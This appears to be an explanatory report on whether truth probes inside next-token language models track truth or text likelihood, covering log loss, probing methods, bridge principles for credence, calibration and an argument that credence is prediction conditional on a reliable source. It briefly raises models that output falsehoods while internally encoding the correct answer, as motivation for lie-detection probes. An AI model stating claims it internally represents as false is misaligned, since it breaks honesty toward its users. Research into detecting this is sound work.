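# Whether truth can be distinguished from likelihood inside a next-token predictor

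## What a next-token predictor estimates and what a truth probe looks for

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of text that contain both true and false statements. In the early 2020s, researchers began to look inside the models for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, partly because they hoped to detect falsehoods that a model outputs even though its internal state encodes the right answer. They disagree about what such a signal would be. Training rewards only the prediction of text, so according to one argument, a model's confidence in a claim can only be a prediction of text under some condition, such as "a reliable source is writing". If so, tracking truth and tracking likelihood are the same thing inside the model.

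### Predicting the next token

A next-token predictor takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the context is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary.

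*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the steps inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which recomputes a token's vector from that token and the ones before it. The final layer uses the vector at the last token to produce probabilities for the next token. The vectors in between are the model's activations, and researchers look for truth in them. Information flows only forward, so in "The earth is round" only the vector at "round" can carry information about the whole sentence.

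The training rule is short. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the loss at each position as

loss = −log P(the token that actually came next | the text so far).

This is the log loss, also called cross-entropy loss. If the next word in the training text is "all", the loss for the model above is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. Training averages these losses over a large amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, so truth can matter only through its effect on what people write.

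This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which adds goals besides predicting existing text. The dispute about truth and likelihood is therefore clearest for the base model.

### The probability of a whole string

Probabilities for single tokens combine into a probability for a string by the chain rule:

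P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, work this out for a very simple model that looks back only one word. They estimated its probabilities by counting words in questions that people put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley, California. For the sentence "I want English food" the factors are 0.25 for "I" at the start of a sentence, 0.33 for "want" after "I", 0.0011 for "English" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "English", and 0.68 for the sentence ending there:

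0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 ≈ 0.000031.

In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because long products shrink towards zero. The log loss of the whole sentence is about 10.4, and the word "English" accounts for 6.8 of that. The same model gives "I want Chinese food" a probability of about 0.00019, six times as high. The difference reflects what people in Berkeley asked for and has no bearing on whether a particular person who typed either sentence meant it.

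A string's text probability is the probability a model gives it as text, with no added condition on who is writing. "Likelihood" here means text probability. In statistics, it means the probability of fixed data as a function of the model, and statisticians can use it to ask which model makes the observed corpus most probable. In this report, the model is fixed and the strings vary. A conditional text probability is the probability of the same string given a stated condition, such as a preceding question or a reliable author.

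### Why the best predictor reproduces errors

In a made-up corpus, the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times, followed by "Canberra", the correct answer, in 70 cases and "Sydney" in 30. Nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the cases apart. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on the next word. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 puts more probability on the truth, but its average loss is 1.39, more than twice as high, because it does very badly in the 30 cases where the author was wrong.

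The result is general. If p(w) is the frequency with which the word w follows a given context, and q(w) is the model's probability for it, the expected loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w),

and this is smallest when q equals p. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accordingly describe the optimal base model as the one that matches the distribution of its training text, though they note that reaching it would take a prohibitive amount of data. Large corpora contain many factual errors, and base models can copy them.

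In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called false answers that have high likelihood on the training distribution "imitative falsehoods". They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. One would expect this pattern if models that predict text better also imitate mistakes better. The result is not decisive, because Lin and colleagues had filtered many of the questions by testing them on GPT-3, and some may have caught weaknesses unrelated to imitation, such as trouble with unusual wording.

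Models also generate falsehoods that they did not copy from their training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated model will generate some even when that text has no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot infer from patterns in the data. For these, the rate of falsehoods is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. A model trained on finite data must spread some probability over birthdays it has never seen, and most of those are wrong.

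### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of confidence that a claim is true, from 0 to 1. Credences are well calibrated if, at every level, they match the share of claims that are true, so about 80% of the claims held with credence 0.8 are true. Kalai and colleagues use an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration does not require much knowledge, since a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated.

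A language model can be calibrated about text without being calibrated about claims. It is calibrated about text if, among the cases where it gives a word probability 0.3, that word comes next about 30% of the time. The log loss pushes towards this, since a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them. In the made-up corpus, the model that gives Sydney 0.3 is perfectly calibrated about text, but that 0.3 is the share of authors who wrongly named Sydney as the capital, rather than the probability that Sydney is the capital.

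The probability of a next token can match the probability that an answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D matched its rate of correct answers well, but matched less well after reinforcement learning. When an exam question is printed with its answer, the answer is usually right, so predicting the next letter well also gives good calibration about the answers. This isn't guaranteed for other kinds of text, and there are several competing ways to turn word probabilities into confidence in a claim.

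### What a probe reads

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect statements whose truth is not in doubt and label each one true or false: "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country" are examples from the data that Levinstein and Herrmann used. They run each statement through the model and record the vector at or near its last token, in one chosen layer. The probe receives only this vector and returns a number between 0 and 1, and training moves that number towards the label. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe an especially simple version. They take the average vector of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻, and compute the difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The probe then scores a new statement by how far its vector x lies along θ:

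score = σ(θ · x),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If true and false statements separate along such a line, researchers speak of a truth direction. Some models have a clearer one than others: *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found no consistent truth direction in some of the models it covered, and linked the difference to how capable the models were.

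Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy on statements it was not trained on or, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) does, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A high figure shows that the activations carry information that correlates with the labels, but not which property the probe has found. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would do about as well as truth on their data, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". These properties are hard to separate from truth because researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and those are mostly statements that textbooks contain and few people dispute.

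A truth probe could also be picking up text probability. On Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth and the log probability from Meta's LLaMA-2-70B correlate at r = 0.85, so a probe that read only text probability could score well on them. Wording alone is a weaker explanation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that predicting Marks and Tegmark's labels from the wording, without access to a model, works hardly better than chance on most of the datasets. That result does not rule out text probability, because a model's estimate of how probable a sentence is draws on everything it has learned, including which cities texts place in which countries. Some probes have failed on new kinds of statement, such as negations, which suggests that they had picked up something other than truth.

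The probe's output is also not necessarily the model's credence. Training penalises the probe for a wrong number, and the language model only supplies the vector from which the probe computes that number.

### Sydney and Canberra

The sentences "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differ only in the last word, so by the chain rule the ratio of their probabilities as text equals the ratio of the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" after the same five words. Even small models can get the answer right. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) quotes a chat model with half a billion parameters as replying, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." After further training, the model gave the same sentence but added, falsely, that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. A correct sentence in the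 output is therefore weak evidence about what, if anything, inside the model tracks the facts.

Suppose a probe gives the Canberra sentence 0.95 and the Sydney sentence 0.05 (again, made-up numbers). The probe may be tracking what is true, since Canberra is the capital. It may be tracking what people usually write, if "Canberra" follows those words more often than "Sydney" in the corpus. Or it may be tracking what a good source would write, since an atlas or an encyclopedia would have "Canberra" even if most casual writers had "Sydney". We can't tell which from this pair alone. Popular misconceptions can help separate what is true from what people usually write. Separating what is true from what a good source would write is much harder, because researchers rely on good sources to label the statements.

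There are four main views of what such a signal could be. One uses the idea of a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a predictor infers because it helps predict what is observed. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a coin's bias, which nobody can see directly but helps predict the next toss.

- On the identity view, a predictor's credence in a claim just is a conditional text probability, such as the probability of the words given that a reliable source is writing.
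- On the latent-variable view, a predictor can represent truth as a separate variable, because doing so improves its predictions.
- On the proxy view, what the predictor represents is something that agrees with truth wherever we can check, such as what trusted texts say.
- On the text-only view, a next-token predictor models word sequences and nothing in it is about truth.

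## From the probability of words to confidence in a claim

Credences attach to claims, but a language model assigns probabilities to words. To read a credence off a model's outputs, researchers need a rule that leads from one to the other, and they have used several. For the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a made-up model might give these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.0000000014 |
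| Probability of "Yes" after "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" | 0.50 |
| Probability of any affirmative answer to that question | 0.64 |
| Affirmative answers as a share of all affirmative and negative answers | 0.80 |
| Confidence the model states when someone asks it for a number | 0.95 |

All of these could come from the same model with the same parameters.

### The probability of the sentence

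By the chain rule, the probability of the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is the probability of the words "The capital of Australia is" (here, two in a billion) times 0.7 for "Canberra". The result is tiny because a text could say so many other things. A longer wording of the same claim usually gets an even lower value. The false sentence about Sydney gets 0.0000000006, which could easily be higher than the probability of a true sentence about the capital of a rarely mentioned country. Credences in a claim and its negation should also add up to 1, but the probabilities of the two sentences add up to far less.

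Comparing two sentences with the same opening removes some of these problems, but the probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, still reflect only what people write after that opening.

### Bridge principles

Asking the model a question seems more promising, because "Yes" is a response to the claim as a whole. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine rules of this kind, which they call bridge principles. The simple bridge principle sets the credence in a claim p equal to the probability of one word:

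cr(p) = P("Yes" | Is it the case that p?).

This gives 0.50 for Canberra. Keeling and Street object that a model can also agree by answering "yes" without the capital letter, "sure" or "absolutely", and nothing justifies counting one of these and ignoring the others. Adding them up gives the additive principle, and a value of 0.64. But a model also gives some probability to irrelevant words (their examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so the affirmative and negative answers together fall short of 1. The normalised bridge principle leaves the irrelevant words out. If A(p) is the total probability of the affirmative answers and N(p) that of the negative ones,

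cr(p) = A(p) / (A(p) + N(p)).

With 0.64 for the affirmative answers and 0.16 for the negative ones, the result is 0.80.

Keeling and Street reject this principle too. Ignoring "triangle" is reasonable because the word expresses no attitude to the claim, but "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" do express one. Suppose a model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.90, and "Yes" and "No" 0.05 each. The normalised principle then yields a credence of 0.5, although the model almost always answers that the claim is probably true. Counting "Probably" as a yes would overstate the credence, since the word expresses only partial confidence. The model's probability for the word is on a different scale from that confidence, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two.

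Keeling and Street also point out that rewording a question changes the probabilities. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask the same thing, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. A bridge principle that uses one of these probabilities needs a reason for preferring it. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and they doubt whether the usual measurements would reveal them if they exist.

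### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend nearly the same formula that Keeling and Street reject. They call their proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts from the idea that a model minimally assents to a claim if "yes" is a sufficiently probable reply to the question whether the claim is true. To turn this into a degree of confidence, they collect all the ways of agreeing into a set AS, including long ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and all the ways of disagreeing into a set DS. Then

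as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summed over every s in AS,

ds(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), summed over every s in DS,

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so the suggested approximation uses only "yes" and "no". If the made-up model gives "No" a probability of 0.12, the approximation for Canberra is 0.50 / 0.62, or 0.81, close to the full value of 0.80. How close it comes for a real model has to be tested.

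Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers on purpose. A rational speaker says "I am certain" only when their credence is very high, and checking whether a model meets this standard requires a measure of its credence that does not already depend on its hedges. This is a good reason to keep hedges out of the definition, but for the model that answers "Probably" 90% of the time, the formula still discards most of the evidence about what it would say.

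The definition also allows a model's credences to be incoherent. Suppose the made-up model, asked whether Canberra is *not* the capital, assents with probability 0.30 and dissents with probability 0.45. Its credence in the negation is then 0.40, which brings the sum of its credences in the claim and its negation to 1.2. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, this counts against the model's rationality but not against the definition, just as a person can hold credences that do not add up to 1.

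The Minimal Assent Connection adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the answer, but always after the same question, "Is it the case that p?". It has no rule for combining the results of different questions, or of different sentences that express p. It gives the model a single credence only because it fixes the question, so Keeling and Street's objection about changes of wording still stands.

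The probability a model gives an answer can change a lot with the wording of the text before it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers across paraphrases of the same sentence. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except a 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen, where it was above 0.71. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five chat models and four sets of questions, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

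The score's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change reordered the answers as well as rescaling their scores. Kim and Kang traced most of the effect to the instruction in the prompt, and asking the model to give only a short guess was enough to produce much of it. This is likely because a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a short answer however confident the model is. The effect was weaker in base models.

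### Describing a source and answering correctly

Even a formula that handled every wording would face another difficulty, which Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, illustrate with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Three different probabilities for "heads" could each be right, depending on what the model is supposed to do:

- **Continuing a text.** People write about heads more often than tails, so an ideal text predictor might give "heads" 0.75 after "The coin landed on". Wagner and Abend call the distribution of the training text the source distribution.
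- **Describing the coin.** The right value is 0.6, the probability of the event itself.
- **Guessing a toss that nobody has seen.** The best guess is heads every time, so an ideal guesser gives "heads" a probability of 1. Someone who always says heads is right 60% of the time. Someone who says heads on 60% of occasions and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The source distribution matches the event only if the writers saw what happened and always reported it faithfully. Writers often leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

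The difference between guessing and describing matters most for the bridge principles. An accurate guesser who thinks heads is 60% likely will answer "Yes" every time someone asks whether the coin landed heads. The normalised formula then gives a credence of 1, although the guesser's confidence is 0.6, and counting more ways of saying yes doesn't fix this. For the same reason, Wagner and Abend reject the assumption that the probability of generating an answer should match the chance that it is correct. They find this assumption in Kalai and Vempala's work on hallucination and elsewhere. If a model's best guess at someone's birthday is 22 March 1958, it should always give that date, even when its confidence is low, and express the doubt in a remark such as "but I'm not sure".

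Text written by people who know the answer is different. The author of an exam's answer key is not guessing, so a model that predicts the key has to spread its probability according to its own uncertainty, as the base version of GPT-4 did. The same holds for longer answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one. The probability of a meaning k after a question x is the sum over all the strings z that express it:

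P(k | x) = Σ P(z | x), summed over every z with meaning k.

When base models answered in a word or a sentence, the probability of the most likely meaning matched the rate of correct answers well, across several model families from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation. If a model gave its most probable meaning a 70% probability but was right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from all the strings with that meaning. Training should produce this simple adjustment if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to express each meaning. They proved part of this argument and supported the rest with experiments. The mechanism partly answers Keeling and Street's complaint that nobody had explained why a model's credences should show up in the distribution of its sampled answers. But it makes the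 model match whatever answers follow the questions in its training data, including popular errors.

### What later training changes

Pretraining estimates a source distribution. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example conversations, using the same log loss. The model still estimates a distribution, but the source is now responses that people wrote or selected for being helpful.

Reinforcement learning changes the goal itself. Developers reward the model for responses that people or a reward model rate highly, and correct answers are among the things they reward. Suppose a claim has a chance c of being true, the model answers "Yes" with probability q and "No" otherwise, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected reward is

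R(q) = qc + (1 − q)(1 − c).

The expected reward is a straight line in q with slope 2c − 1, so for any c above 0.5 the best q is 1. Under the log loss, the best q is c when a share c of the writers say yes. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which keeps q below 1, but the reward still pushes q away from c.

After this training, "Yes" is the reply of a particular character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the trained model as good at predicting what its Assistant, the persona that users talk to, might say. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a similar idea, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. On this description, the 0.50 for "Yes" in the made-up example is the probability that the Assistant agrees. It is still a probability of text, but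 it is conditional on a speaker whom developers have trained to be accurate, so estimating it is close to predicting what a reliable source would say.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration of base models, in line with the results for GPT-4. The training could have made these models overconfident. Wagner and Abend would say instead that the models' answer probabilities no longer estimate correctness, so nobody should expect them to be calibrated. The calibration figures alone fit both explanations.

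This creates a problem for the Minimal Assent Connection. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. If you aren't a head chef, believing that you are one is defective, but imagining it is not. The internal states of a purely pretrained model are supposed to help predict text, so a false representation that does this is not defective. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that such models do not generally have beliefs, while models trained for truthfulness may have them, although they acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they take to be true. The formula measures strength of belief only in models that have beliefs, and on this account the best candidates are models whose training also pushes their answers towards a firm yes or no. In these models, a value near 1 may reflect a policy of giving the best answer as much as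 high confidence.

### Confidence stated in words

Asking the model for a number avoids this problem. If the question is how likely the coin is to land heads, the correct answer is "60%", and a model that aims to answer correctly should say so. Wagner and Abend consider this the only common method meant to give the probability of an event, though they add that models are often unreliable at it.

The confidence a model states is still text that it generates. Keeling and Street note that each report is one of several the model could have given, so a single "95%" proves little. Repeating the question helps, but the spread of replies depends on sampling settings such as temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes probable tokens more dominant, turning probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06, without changing anything the model has learned. Keeling and Street suggest keeping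 the temperature used in training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution.

Stated confidence and token probability often disagree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's activations just after its answer explained a substantial part of the variation in its stated confidence (38% at the best layer) that no combination of the answer's token probabilities could account for. Stated confidence therefore draws on something besides those probabilities, but that need not make it a better estimate of the truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit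 to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. How well token probabilities predicted abstention was closely related to how well they predicted correctness.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid choosing one output as the credence. They treat belief as a latent variable z between 0 and 1, and each output as a noisy sign of it. For 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf and forecasting social science experiments), they gave models 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

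logit P(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z / (1 − z). If α is 0 and β is 1, the probability of a yes equals z. If β is 5, a z of 0.6 already gives a yes with probability 0.88.

For highly capable models, a value of z inferred from some outputs explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the others, and a single stated probability was a fairly good measure of z. The strongest models also came closer to a threshold, where they output yes almost always above some value of z and almost never below it. Wagner and Abend's argument predicts this threshold behavior for accurate guessers, and the behavior makes the probability of a yes a poor guide to the size of z.

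This is the best available reply to the objection about rewording, because no single prompt defines the belief and the evidence for z is that it predicts responses to the other prompts. It also fits Kumaran's result, because in both studies stated confidence predicts what a model will do. But a number that predicts a model's outputs could be an estimate of either whether the claim is true or what an accurate assistant would say about it.

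### Which likelihood

"Likelihood" could mean the probability of the sentence, but it could also mean the probability of "Yes" after a question, or the probability that the model writes "95%". A true sentence about an obscure town can be very improbable as text even though "Yes" is almost certain after the matching question. If a probe scores that sentence as true, its score is not tracking the probability of the sentence, but it could still be tracking the probability of the answer. The correlation between truth and likelihood in Marks and Tegmark's data involves only the sentence's probability, so statements chosen to remove it may leave truth and the probability of "Yes" as closely linked as before. Anyone who claims that truth is or is not likelihood has to specify which string they mean, what comes before it, who is supposed to be speaking, and whether the model is a base model or has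 been trained further.

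## The argument that credence is prediction conditional on a reliable source

According to the identity view, a base model's credence in a claim p is the probability it gives to one particular piece of text, namely a reliable source's statement that p in answer to the question whether p. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All that a pure predictor has are probabilities of text under conditions.
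2. To be confident that p is true is to be equally confident that p.
3. A reliable source asserts p when p is so, and denies p when it is not.
4. Therefore, the probability that such a source asserts p equals the predictor's credence in p, which is also its credence that p is true.

If the argument works, a probe that measures a base model's confidence in a claim is measuring a prediction about text, and nothing else in the model could count as tracking truth.

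### Who holds which part

No publication seems to give the whole argument, so it is reconstructed here from works that contain parts of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the first premise. It argues that people can condition a language model only on observations, such as certain words appearing on a web page, and never directly on facts. The second premise comes from the philosophy of truth, where deflationists in particular rely on it.

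*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) comes closest to the third premise and the conclusion in its discussion of the biased coin. There, the probability of the text matches that of the event if writers saw the outcome and always report it faithfully. Wagner and Abend think writers rarely meet this condition, so they do not accept the argument as a whole. The Minimal Assent Connection of Hofweber and colleagues derives a credence from the probability of "yes", but does not require the speaker to be reliable.

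One training proposal comes close to putting the conclusion into practice. During pretraining, the model would learn a vector for each author that helps to predict that author's words. Developers would supply the author's name where they know it, and the model would infer the vector where they don't. If one dimension of the vectors turned out to track how knowledgeable the author is, developers could set it to its maximum and generate what such an author would write. They would probably have to train the whole network further before it could represent an author more knowledgeable than any real one, and after that it would no longer be a pure predictor.

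Some alignment researchers describe a language model as a simulator of whatever processes produce text. Given a question, it predicts what text would come next, which may not be an honest attempt at an answer. To get a correct answer, the user has to supply a text whose likely continuation is what an accurate source would write. Someone can use this method without believing that the model's credence consists in a prediction of what such a source would write.

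### From a source's answer to a credence

The third premise describes a perfect source. Real sources make mistakes, and the argument can allow for them. Suppose that a source answers either p or not-p, and is right with probability r whichever of the two is the case. Let c be the predictor's credence in p, and q the probability it gives to the source saying p. The source can say p because p is so and the source is right, which has probability rc. It can also say p because p is not so and the source is wrong, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − c). Adding these gives

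q = rc + (1 − r)(1 − c).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives q = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)c, and solving for c gives

c = (q − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1).

As r approaches 1, the term 1 − r goes to 0 and 2r − 1 goes to 1, so q approaches c. The difference between them is

q − c = (1 − r)(1 − 2c),

which is never larger than 1 − r. For a source that is right more than half the time, q lies between c and one half, because the chance of error pulls the forecast towards the middle. At r = 0.5 the formula breaks down. A source that is right half the time says p half the time whatever the facts are, so its answers carry no information about p.

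The result depends on getting r right. A forecast of 0.14 corresponds to a credence of 0.13 if r is 0.99, 0.10 if r is 0.95 and 0.05 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.8, no credence fits, because the forecast for such a source can't fall below 0.2.

### A popular misconception

Suppose that p is a popular misconception. When a text answers the question whether p, the predictor expects the writer to be casual in 90% of cases and careful in the other 10%. Casual writers say p 80% of the time. Careful sources are right with probability 0.95. The predictor has seen few careful sources on this particular question, but everything else it has learned makes p unlikely, so its credence in p is 0.1. Its forecast for one further careful source is

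q = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14,

and its text probability for p, with nothing to show who is writing, is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.734.

Someone who knows that the forecast is 0.14 and that r is 0.95 can work back to the credence, (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.1. The text probability of 0.734 is no use for this without also knowing the mix of writers and what the casual ones say. Changing the mix changes the text probability and leaves the other two numbers alone:

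| Share of casual writers | Text probability of p | Forecast for one careful source | Credence in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.734 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.206 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The 0.14 is a forecast for one source, not the share of careful sources that say p. That share is about 95% if p is true and about 5% if p is false. The forecast averages over the predictor's uncertainty about whether p is true, and it should change quickly as evidence arrives. The odds on p start at 1 to 9. A careful source is 19 times as likely to say p if p is true as if p is false (0.95 / 0.05), so after one of them says p, the odds are 19 to 9 and the credence is 0.68. The forecast for a second, independent source rises to 0.66. If 0.14 were a long-run frequency, like the bias of a coin, that forecast would still be 0.14.

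Credence in this argument is therefore the model's prediction conditional on a reliable source, not the unconditional probability of the text. Popular errors are often more probable as text than the truth, as with GPT-3 and the broken mirror, because most text about mirrors and bad luck does not come from careful sources. This is a common objection to the identity view, but it is what the view predicts. Wagner and Abend make a similar point about the shape of the Earth. About 10% of American adults in a survey said that it is flat, but a model with access to the scientific evidence should not therefore give a flat Earth a probability of 10%. A defender of the identity view can agree, because on that view credence is the forecast for a reliable source.

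The weights on the two kinds of writer can also change from 0.9 and 0.1, because earlier text can contain clues about who is writing. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simple case in which a hidden variable determines whether a whole text is truthful or random. The probability of a true continuation is again a weighted average of its probabilities in the two cases.

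### What a predictor can be conditioned on

The premise that a predictor has only probabilities of text is plausible as a description of its inputs and outputs. Hubinger and colleagues explain it with an example from a report on latent knowledge, meaning a predictor's internal understanding of the actual state of the world. The predictor forecasts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put up a screen showing a picture of it, and the camera's view would not change. Someone using the predictor can condition it on the camera showing a diamond, but not on a diamond being there.

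For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet, which developers then collect and filter into training data. A user therefore can't directly impose the condition "a reliable source is writing". They can only supply text that suggests it, such as the name or web address of an encyclopedia, and this could be faked or mislabelled. A further problem for the argument is whether a predictor could tell a reliable source from one that merely looks reliable.

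The same work also gives a reason to doubt the premise. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor as a network of hidden states that correspond to aspects of the world, which the model uses to work out the most likely observations. Suppose such a predictor gives a probability of 0.7 to the diamond still being in the vault and 0.3 to a theft hidden by a screen. The camera will show a diamond in both cases, so the predictor gives that observation a probability of 1, while the 0.7 belongs to a hidden state about the diamond. If language models work like this, the premise is true of their inputs and outputs but false of their internal states, which are what a probe reads. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a plausible way to think about current models and did not test it.

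A defender of the identity view can answer that the 0.7 is also a forecast of an observation, since the predictor would assign a probability of about 0.7 to a guard entering the vault and reporting a diamond. This shows that a better source brings the forecast closer to the credence, but not that the forecast comes first. The probability of the guard's report is about 0.7 because the guard would check whether the diamond is there, and the predictor could use the same hidden state to predict the police report and the insurance claim.

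The premise would be easier to defend as a claim about training, because the log loss scores only the probabilities a model assigns to text. But rewarding one kind of output does not limit what a system computes to produce it, just as a pupil marked only on final answers may still do long division to reach them.

### Confidence in a claim and confidence that it is true

The second premise relies on the equivalence schema, the principle that it is true that p if and only if p. Probability theory requires equal credences in claims that are certain to have the same truth value, so someone who is certain of the equivalence must be as confident that p is true as they are that p.

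Deflationists about truth think there is little more to truth than this schema. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey argued for an early version of this idea in 1927, saying that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered. On this account, the word "true" is useful mainly for generalising, as when "Everything in the atlas is true" replaces a very long list of claims about rivers and capitals. The premise does not depend on deflationism, because philosophers who think truth is correspondence to the facts usually accept the schema too. They disagree with deflationists only about whether it leaves anything to explain.

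Deflationism makes the identity view more attractive. If a credence of 0.1 that p is true is just a credence of 0.1 in p, then a predictor with a credence in every claim needs nothing further called truth. But this leaves open what a credence in p consists of. The schema lets us replace "p is true" with "p", but not "p" with "a reliable source says p". Canberra would still be the capital of Australia if every atlas had left it out. To justify the second replacement, a defender of the identity view would need an epistemic theory of truth, on which a claim is true if people would accept it under ideal conditions of inquiry, and deflationists generally reject such theories.

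Sentences also differ from claims, since one sentence can make different claims in different contexts. "The capital of Georgia is Atlanta" is true if it is about the American state and false if it is about the country, whose capital is Tbilisi. A predictor that is unsure which Georgia a text is about could give the sentence a 0.6 chance of being true while having a credence near 1 in the claim about the state and near 0 in the claim about the country. The 0.6 then reflects uncertainty about which claim the sentence makes. Wording the question clearly removes much of this uncertainty, but people who test models on sentences without context have to watch for it.

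### What reliable sources choose to mention

The third premise is the weakest as stated. A source can be perfectly reliable, in the sense of never asserting anything false, and still not assert p when p is true, because it covers other topics.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, make this precise by separating the probability of a text, p(z), from the probability that the text is true, p(⟦z⟧). Here ⟦z⟧ is the set of states of the world in which z is true. Their simplest speaker is "uniformly truthful" and picks at random from all the sentences they consider true. If n(w) is the number of sentences that are true in a state w, the probability of a sentence x is

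p(x) = the average over w of ⟦x⟧(w) / n(w),

where ⟦x⟧(w) is 1 if x is true in w and 0 otherwise. If there are always 1,000 true sentences, a sentence that is true in every state has a text probability of only 0.001.

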